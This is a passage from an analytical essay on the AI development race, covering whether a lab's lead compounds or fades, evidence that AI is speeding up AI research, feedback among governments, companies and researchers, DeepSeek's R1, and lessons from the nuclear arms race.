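The researchers fear that their former colleagues will now be afraid to speak up or to work with outside safety groups. That could weaken cooperation between labs, because people who negotiate a shared safety limit have to discuss what their companies are building. A lab worried about losing its lead has good reason to restrict such conversations, since it can't easily tell in advance which ones will give a rival useful information. Wang coined the term "pacing," which the July employee statement on slowing AI development popularized across the industry.

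In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in independent evaluators. If Amodei is right about recruitment, job candidates could put more pressure on OpenAI to do so by asking about the dismissals before they accept an offer.

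## Whether a lead in AI grows or disappears

Researchers who change jobs take part of their old lab's lead with them, but other forces make leads grow. Whether racing makes sense depends largely on which effect is stronger. If a small lead compounds, whoever comes second may never catch up, so taking large risks to avoid coming second is rational. If leads fade, the winner gets only a few months of extra sales and influence, and a competitor loses little by slowing down. Bessent must believe that leads compound if he thinks nothing else matters once China pulls ahead, while the Lawfare article that predicts minimal rewards for leading assumes that they fade.

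### How a lead could compound

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies, one of which gets a head start in AGI. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself and no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. This advantage can begin with a modest lead and no sudden breakthrough, whereas Nick Bostrom's better-known "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for world domination.

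The model tracks how far ahead the leader is in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in the hardware that runs it. Some versions add a gap in other capital. Three loops can widen these gaps. Better AI can help build even better AI. It also attracts more users, whose use produces data and experience that improve it further. Income from AI pays for more chips and data centers, which allow wider use. The gaps can narrow as the follower copies technology, the leader's market fills up, and other countries build their own hardware.

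When chips are plentiful, the first two gaps decide the outcome. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use. Once the head start is over, they change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *βz* − *ax*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *bz*

Here *β* is how much wider use improves the leader's AI, *ρ* is how much better AI widens its use, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would close if left alone. These are Richardson's equations without the fixed terms, and the same condition determines whether the gaps close (*ab* is greater than *βρ*) or grow (*ab* is smaller). A strong loop makes both sides build more in Richardson's model, whereas in Sytsma's it makes one side pull away.

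In one of Sytsma's scenarios, *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone. But *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, exceeds the product of *a* and *b*, 0.04, so the lead grows even though the technology keeps leaking to the follower. In another scenario, *a* and *b* are both 0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The product of *β* and *ρ* is now smaller than the product of *a* and *b*, so the lead disappears. If AI improves itself strongly enough, *a* becomes negative and the lead grows whatever the other values are.

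A shortage of chips can hold the leader back, because using AI more widely takes more hardware. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware, the shortage protects its lead, since the poorer follower can't keep up. Sytsma finds that a follower does much better by acting while the gap is small. Later action can still break the feedback loops that run through use and income, but it does little against AI that improves itself.

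Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values, and leads compounded in some and faded in others. The share in which they compounded is weak evidence of how likely that is in reality, because nobody has measured *β* or *ρ*. Sytsma lets each of these fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while *a* is at most 0.30 and *b* at most 0.36. With plentiful chips, more than 85 percent of random draws from these ranges would make a lead grow. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can do any job a person can, that it works reliably, and that the rates stay constant. A follower might instead copy harder as it fell further behind, in which case the gap could become very large but would eventually stop growing.

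### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement would make the first of these loops much stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." Others also use it for the early stages. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry and cited OpenAI's own account of it.

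Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was contributing more than 80 percent of the company's new code and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, Quartz reported. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much.

None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. METR (2026) found that the eightfold rise in code fits two very different possibilities. In one, AI has made coding more than 20 times as fast, but the extra code is worth little because something else is holding up the research. In the other, AI has sped up coding much less, but the extra code is worth a lot.

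METR then measured progress more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

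Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could copy what it knows if they saw it. Its public statements had also been more modest than its private ones. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in an August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2," while figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

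Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a lab's overall progress requires speeding up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Part of the progress comes from using more computing power for training, which AI researchers don't speed up, so the lab's algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Good ideas also become harder to find as the lab uses them up, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten, while Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

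Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, a shortage of computing power substantially holds back a lab whose researchers have become ten times as fast.

Faster progress could also come from a new technique, which gives its inventor a lead only until others adopt it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and the best fit was a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models such as o1. The shift to reasoning models can't easily explain METR's result, though, because METR's baseline runs to October 2025 and already includes many months of them.

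METR also tracks public models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. It found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

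Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction takes similar judgment, so people may remain a bottleneck there for some time.

Faster research widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. If AI doubles every lab's speed, the distance between them stays the same, but the follower reaches the leader's current level in half the time. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or both are speeding up equally.

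### How leads erode

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, spares a follower much of the trial and error that produced that model. In January 2025 DeepSeek openly used this method on its own work, improving several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Developers usually forbid rivals to distill their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

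A follower that relies on distillation will struggle to overtake the leader, because it trains its model to imitate one that already exists. It also needs access to the stronger model, which the leader can deny by not releasing it.

Open-weight releases spread abilities more widely. All four 2026 releases in the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) came from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI. But a downloaded model doesn't come with everything needed to build its successor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data.

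Open models also push prices down. In September, by Mozilla's figures, the best one scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and cost 60 percent as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. Commoditization would also weaken the loop in Sytsma's model that runs through income, because the leader would have less to spend on hardware. So far, Anthropic's revenue has kept growing despite cheaper competition.

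### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If no Chinese lab has a better closed model, 93 days is also roughly how far China is behind the American frontier.

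The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on November 4, and it fell further behind each day afterward. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026. These figures show no clear trend. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index and found a slightly wider gap than the three months Epoch AI had measured in October 2025.

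Open models are further behind in cybersecurity than on general indexes. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, had a lag of six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The general indexes may therefore understate how far behind China is in a skill that matters to its military.

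The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a lab that is three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can. If they doubled every seven months, the same lead would let it handle tasks only about 1.3 times as long.

All these comparisons use public models, but labs have better ones they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. He also quotes Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, who says that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, so they get more out of even the same model.

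The gap between two developers' release dates differs from their real gap when one holds its model longer before release. Suppose the leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases an equally good one three months after that, having held it for one month. The releases are three months apart, but the follower is actually five months behind. During the three months before the leader's release, the leader can use its model for research, while the follower can't yet distill it.

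### A six-month lead

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these forces combine. Suppose one lab is six months ahead, measured in months of research at its rival's normal pace. Each month of lead makes the leader's research 5 percent faster, because its better AI helps with the work. With a six-month lead, its research is therefore 30 percent faster, and it gains an extra 0.9 months each quarter. The rival closes a fixed share of the gap each quarter through distillation, published research and hiring.

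| Share of the gap the rival closes each quarter | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.9 months | 2.6 months | 1.7 months |
| 15% | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 5% | 8.8 months | 12.9 months | 18.8 months |

Faster research increases the lead by 15 percent a quarter, so the lead grows if the rival closes less than 15 percent a quarter and shrinks if the rival closes more. The initial size of the lead doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks. A lab that started three months ahead would have half the lead in every cell, but its lead would grow or shrink at the same percentage rate.

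The calculation also shows how much a pause would reduce the lead. In June, Anthropic warned that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead." Suppose the leader pauses just long enough to give up three of its six months. If the rival closes 25 percent of the gap each quarter, the lead two years later is only 1.3 months smaller than it would have been without the pause. If the rival closes 5 percent, it is 6.4 months smaller.

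Compounding may run into limits. If a shortage of computing power kept the leader from ever being more than 30 percent faster, its lead in the bottom row would still grow to 18 months and then level off. A lead of that length could matter a great deal, especially to a government that fears what its rival might do in the meantime.

Nobody knows the true values. The publicly visible lags, roughly two to six months for more than two years, most resemble the middle row, but part of the leader's advantage is not public and METR's evidence of acceleration is only about a year old. An agreement to restrict AI-driven research, like the one Coxon wanted between Anthropic and OpenAI, would lower the 5 percent. Stopping distillation would reduce the share of the gap that the rival closes. A longer lead would give an American lab more room to be careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but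 it would also make second place worse and give Chinese developers a stronger reason to hurry.

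## How the three kinds of competition strengthen one another

When one AI lab leads another, officials see the lead as a sign of how their country is doing, and investors use it to decide where to put their money. Their responses change how hard labs and researchers compete, which in turn changes the lead.

### What companies get from governments

American technology companies have cited China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. That year, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor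 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models, so the warning about China may not have mattered.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and cited the country in support of every policy it proposed. One of these policies was looser copyright rules for training data, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give as an example of this tactic. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

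Politicians have picked up the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that some senators repeated the industry's claim that unrestricted development protects American values. But companies use the same argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to hold China back, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

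Governments have given the companies much of what they wanted. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. When the Commerce Department dropped Biden's worldwide chip rule that May, it said the rule would have stifled innovation, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). In its AI Action Plan, the administration promised to approve data centers faster and buy more AI, and it discouraged states from regulating the technology. Trump signed an order opening federal land to data centers the day the plan was released.

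The Pentagon's budget request for AI also rose, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged it to spend more to counter China. In return, governments get companies more willing to work with the military. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that in February 2025 Google dropped its long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons. European governments have joined the race, with a €20 billion plan for very large data centers and about €110 billion of investment pledges in France.

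It is hard to tell how much lobbying influenced these policies, because some of the officials came from the industry and may have favored the policies anyway. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI czar, was a technology investor, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

### What money and researchers add

Government support makes AI a safer investment, and some of the extra capital goes to researchers. Meta's capital spending was about $39 billion in 2024, and it planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026 as it tried to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*). That was about twice its 2025 budget, so a researcher who could make the spending slightly more productive was worth about twice as much to Meta. Higher offers persuade more researchers to move, and their moves can help rivals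 catch up, which gives governments and investors a new reason to worry.

Researchers also influence governments directly. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of computing power as a strategic chokepoint to people who worked on AI alignment. Several officials behind the 2022 chip controls had links to that community, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. People who feared a dangerous race therefore helped give the US government one of its main means of competing in it.

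Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has been part of the race at all three levels. In 2024 he published a widely read essay urging the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

Governments influence researchers in turn. China has told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Such advice keeps knowledge in China, but it also gives researchers in the two countries fewer chances to build trust.

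### Why three levels can run away when two would not

Suppose that states, companies and researchers each add 0.6 units of effort for every unit that either of the other two adds. If only companies and states respond to each other, their responses shrink toward zero. Companies add 1 unit, states respond with 0.6, companies add another 0.36, and so on. The same happens with any other pair.

When all three groups are involved, each responds to the other two at once. If every group adds 1 unit, each sees 2 extra units and responds by adding 1.2. In the next round each adds 1.44, then 1.73, and the increases keep growing, so the three relationships are unstable together even though each would be stable alone.

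These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the gains, and "effort" covers things as different as a government's subsidies and a researcher's working hours.

Richardson's equations for two states extend easily to three groups. Let *S*, *C* and *R* be the efforts of states, companies and researchers. As in the earlier example, each group has a drag of 1 and would make some effort, represented by the 10, even if the others did nothing:

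d*S*/d*t* = 0.6(*C* + *R*) − *S* + 10

d*C*/d*t* = 0.6(*S* + *R*) − *C* + 10

d*R*/d*t* = 0.6(*S* + *C*) − *R* + 10

The groups' efforts level off if the largest eigenvalue of the gains is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of responses multiplies the efforts once they have settled into the proportions that grow fastest. It is 0.6 for any two groups and 1.2 for all three.

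If states and researchers stop responding to each other but both still respond to companies, one unit of company effort draws 0.6 units from each of them. Each of those responses draws 0.36 units back from companies. That makes 0.72 over two rounds, or about 0.85 per round (the square root of 0.72), so the system is stable again. The table shows companies' effort in each case if everyone starts from zero.

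| | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and one other group | 13.8 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 25 |
| All three groups | 24.6 | 319 | 2,680 | No limit |
| All three, with no link between states and researchers | 19.7 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 79 |

Cutting the link between states and researchers in only one direction has less effect than cutting it in both. If states stop responding to researchers but researchers still respond to states, the eigenvalue is 0.97 and companies level off at 400. Weakening every link by a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.45, is more effective, and companies then level off at 100.

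The example leaves out rivalry within each group, such as between Anthropic and OpenAI or between Washington and Beijing. If each group also added 0.2 units in response to every unit of its own effort, all the eigenvalues would rise by 0.2. Cutting the link between states and researchers would then leave the largest eigenvalue at 1.05, so the system would still be unstable. Researchers also use that link to warn governments about danger, and the equations don't include the harm of losing those warnings.

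### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and within about a week it had affected states, companies and researchers. Some of the causal links are documented because the people involved said what they were reacting to, while others are only inferred, mostly from timing.

The claim that American training helped DeepSeek's researchers build R1 is an inference. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of 201 authors of the company's first five papers. They found that 49 had worked or studied at an American institution, 31 of them for only a year. In a 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, they counted more authors and found that 70 percent of those who had moved between countries ended up in China. They probably brought some knowledge with them. But the catalog behind the 2025 study lists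 DeepSeek authors at a Boston children's hospital and a drug company, so it may have confused some people with others of the same name. Career histories also don't show which ideas people brought home.

DeepSeek published the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers first gave a model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had it write 16 solutions to each. A program marked every solution. Training then made the model more likely to produce solutions that scored above their group's average and less likely to produce the others. Each solution's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

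This raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, without using worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek added other kinds of training to make the final R1's answers easier to read. A competitor with a good model and enough chips could try the same method.

When investors reacted to R1 on January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent, wiping out $589 billion of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, that investors thought a fast follower could capture many of the gains, in which case being at the frontier wasn't worth the far greater cost. If they had kept to that view, R1 would have reduced the capital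 available for frontier AI. Meta's shares rose by nearly 2 percent the same day, perhaps because cheaper methods help a company that buys chips.

R1 affected what the US government said, with Trump calling it "a wake-up call for our industries," but the evidence that it affected policy is weaker. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to have revoked Biden's executive order, but Trump revoked it on the day R1 came out, so he can't have been responding to the uproar. *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (Mintz, 2025) reports that the administration was already working on its AI Action Plan when lawmakers and companies reacted to R1 by calling for tighter chip controls. In April the government did begin to require licenses for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. R1 may have contributed to that decision, but this is an inference.

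OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised, "we will pull up some releases," according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. Four days later, OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini. It had already unveiled the o3 models in December, so nobody outside the company knows how many days or weeks earlier o3-mini came out because of DeepSeek's R1. Altman then admitted that OpenAI had lost some of its lead and might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, according to Pastor's *Sam Altman Says He Was Wrong About Open Source*. OpenAI released open-weight models that August.

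Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek's methods (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*). Zuckerberg told investors that he hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances, and he also drew a patriotic argument from its success. He expected one open-source standard to prevail worldwide, and Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* quotes him as saying that it should be an American one for "our kind of own national advantage," an argument Meta could also make to the US government.

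The effect on spending is the least supported of these links. R1 clearly did not slow the build-out, but there is little evidence that it sped it up. Meta announced its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025 after R1 came out but before the sell-off. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Weighs In on DeepSeek and AI Spending* notes that the announcement came within days of the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project by OpenAI and its partners. Meta may have been responding to Stargate rather than R1, or to neither. After the sell-off, Meta reaffirmed the plan, and Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for spending.

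### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics argue that people who warn about the AI race help create it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, takes this view in its 2025 annual report, *Artificial Power*, by Brennan, Kak and Myers West. According to the report, companies have used the idea of an arms race with China to oppose a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill, and since about 2023 the same idea has also brought them subsidies, investment and export controls. The report argues that the idea makes demands for accountability look like a threat to the nation and makes the companies seem too strategically important to fail. It concedes that not all of them benefit, because chip controls have shut Nvidia out of a huge market.

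In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the dangers of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. They warned that a race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

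In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, and add that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it agreed to sell H200 chips to China. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. These criticisms are less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work.

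Talk could have this effect in the three-group example by raising the gains. An official who constantly hears that second place means ruin will respond more strongly to the same Chinese model. If such talk raised every gain from 0.45 to 0.6, the system would go from stable to runaway before anyone had built anything new.

There is some evidence that American talk of a race makes it harder to argue for AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. At the plan's launch, Trump said, "America is the country that started the AI race," according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). In 2024, a US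 congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, repeats a journalist's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Such a program could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat.

Others reply that the rivalry would exist whatever anyone called it. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026), whose founders include Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, argues that AI is becoming part of the industrial base on which economic and military power rest, so a country that ignored it would become weaker. US restrictions on chips and Chinese restrictions on rare earths both did real damage. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect," in which American controls lead a cornered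 China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. R1 was also a good model that anyone could test, so investors could recognize its quality without hearing about it from lobbyists.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition for a limited pool of researchers and China's ambition to lead the world in AI. The two sides disagree more about the goal of the rivalry than about whether it exists. Chips, revenue and military uses are worth competing for whether or not AGI is near. There is much less support for the claim that China is rushing to reach AGI first, which is the claim companies find most useful against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race does harm abroad as well as at home, because it has reduced international agreements on AI to unenforceable statements of principle.

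### What holds the race back

A company's supply of chips and electricity limits how far it can respond to a rival. DeepSeek admitted in early 2025 that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that export controls had so far cut China's capacity to train AI by only 10 to 15 percent, though he expected the gap to grow. In the United States, power plants and grid connections can take years to build, however much money is available.

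Governments also hinder their own AI ambitions. Within a week of celebrating Stargate, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its best chips made. Trager pointed out that the tariffs would make the new data centers much more expensive. By then, China had adopted extensive safety rules for its AI companies, and it later kept out American chips they wanted.

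Alarm can slow the race as well as speed it up. When Anthropic revealed in April 2026 what its Mythos model could do, the Trump administration took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. The employees who called for a slowdown in July addressed their statement to Washington, trying to use researchers' influence on the state to slow the race. If states in the three-group example cut their effort by 0.3 units for every unit that companies add, and every other gain stays at 0.6, the eigenvalue falls from 1.2 to 0.82 and companies' effort levels off at about 73.

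Members of the public can slow the race by opposing data centers near their homes or voting for politicians who promise regulation. Companies respond to this opposition too. Meta has launched two political action committees, one of them focused on AI policy in California, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched another that raised more than $100 million. Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group that Meta funds, has said that a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign is trying to turn Americans against data centers.

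## What the nuclear arms race shows

Many once-secret papers from the nuclear arms race are now public, so historians can often check what the participants believed about their rivals against the truth. People in the AI race can rarely check their own beliefs this way. Scientists, military organizations and governments all drove the nuclear arms race, and some of them tried to stop it.

### Szilard's plan for secrecy

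Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared an atomic bomb years before anyone knew how to make one. In January 1939 he learned that scientists in Germany had split uranium atoms with neutrons. If each split released more neutrons, those could split other atoms in a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot was studying this possibility in Paris, and on February 2 Szilard wrote to him that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject.

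In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work but did not mention secrecy. Joliot therefore knew he had a competitor, but not that Fermi might withhold his results. In March, Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

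Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Prominent British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised their support, but Joliot refused.

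He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from two refugees rather than from Fermi. If others published first, his team could lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected the papers to reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken press release had convinced him that the Americans had already published the main result.

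Most of these are the worries of a player in an assurance game. Joliot feared staying silent while others published, and there is no sign that he wanted them to stay silent so he could get ahead. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them about it. Instead, the French published an estimate in April that each fission released three or four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

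A similar plan worked a year later. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. That June, as France was falling to the German army, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on uranium before printing them. The US government took no part in the arrangement, under which Breit's committee circulated the sensitive papers privately and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates.

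Breit needed agreement in only one country, and his colleagues could now see the danger. His committee slowed foreign rivals while American research continued, but it did not stop anyone from working on a bomb. AI labs' secrecy has much the same effect today, slowing rivals while the labs' own research continues.

### Why the Manhattan Project outlived its purpose

While trying to keep the research secret, Szilard also worked with Albert Einstein to get the US government to support it, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came from Britain to join the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, had the same fear. He hoped an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

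According to *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article by Joseph Rotblat, the Manhattan Project's director, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

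Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. They most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists on the project had no moral qualms. His account of their motives relies on his memory of conversations from decades earlier and is no substitute for a survey, though the number who left is well established.

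The German army had given up on building a bomb in 1942. For more than two years, the Americans unknowingly raced a rival that had dropped out. When they found out, they did not slow down. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder than after Germany surrendered. In Richardson's equations, a state eases off when its rival does. By 1945, however, the project had cost nearly $2 billion, its scientists were close to an answer, and its leaders had found other enemies to attack or threaten with the bomb.

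Rotblat's departure could hardly persuade anyone else to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets. When the accusation proved unfounded, they still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Coxon, by contrast, publicly explained why he was leaving Anthropic.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later, the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans began to fear a "missile gap," a large Soviet lead in these weapons. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) gives the official estimates of Soviet strength:

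| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 possible |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |

Even the last estimate was too high. The Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and historians usually put the number in September 1961 at four. So the 1960 forecast was about 35 to 50 times too high. The United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during those years.

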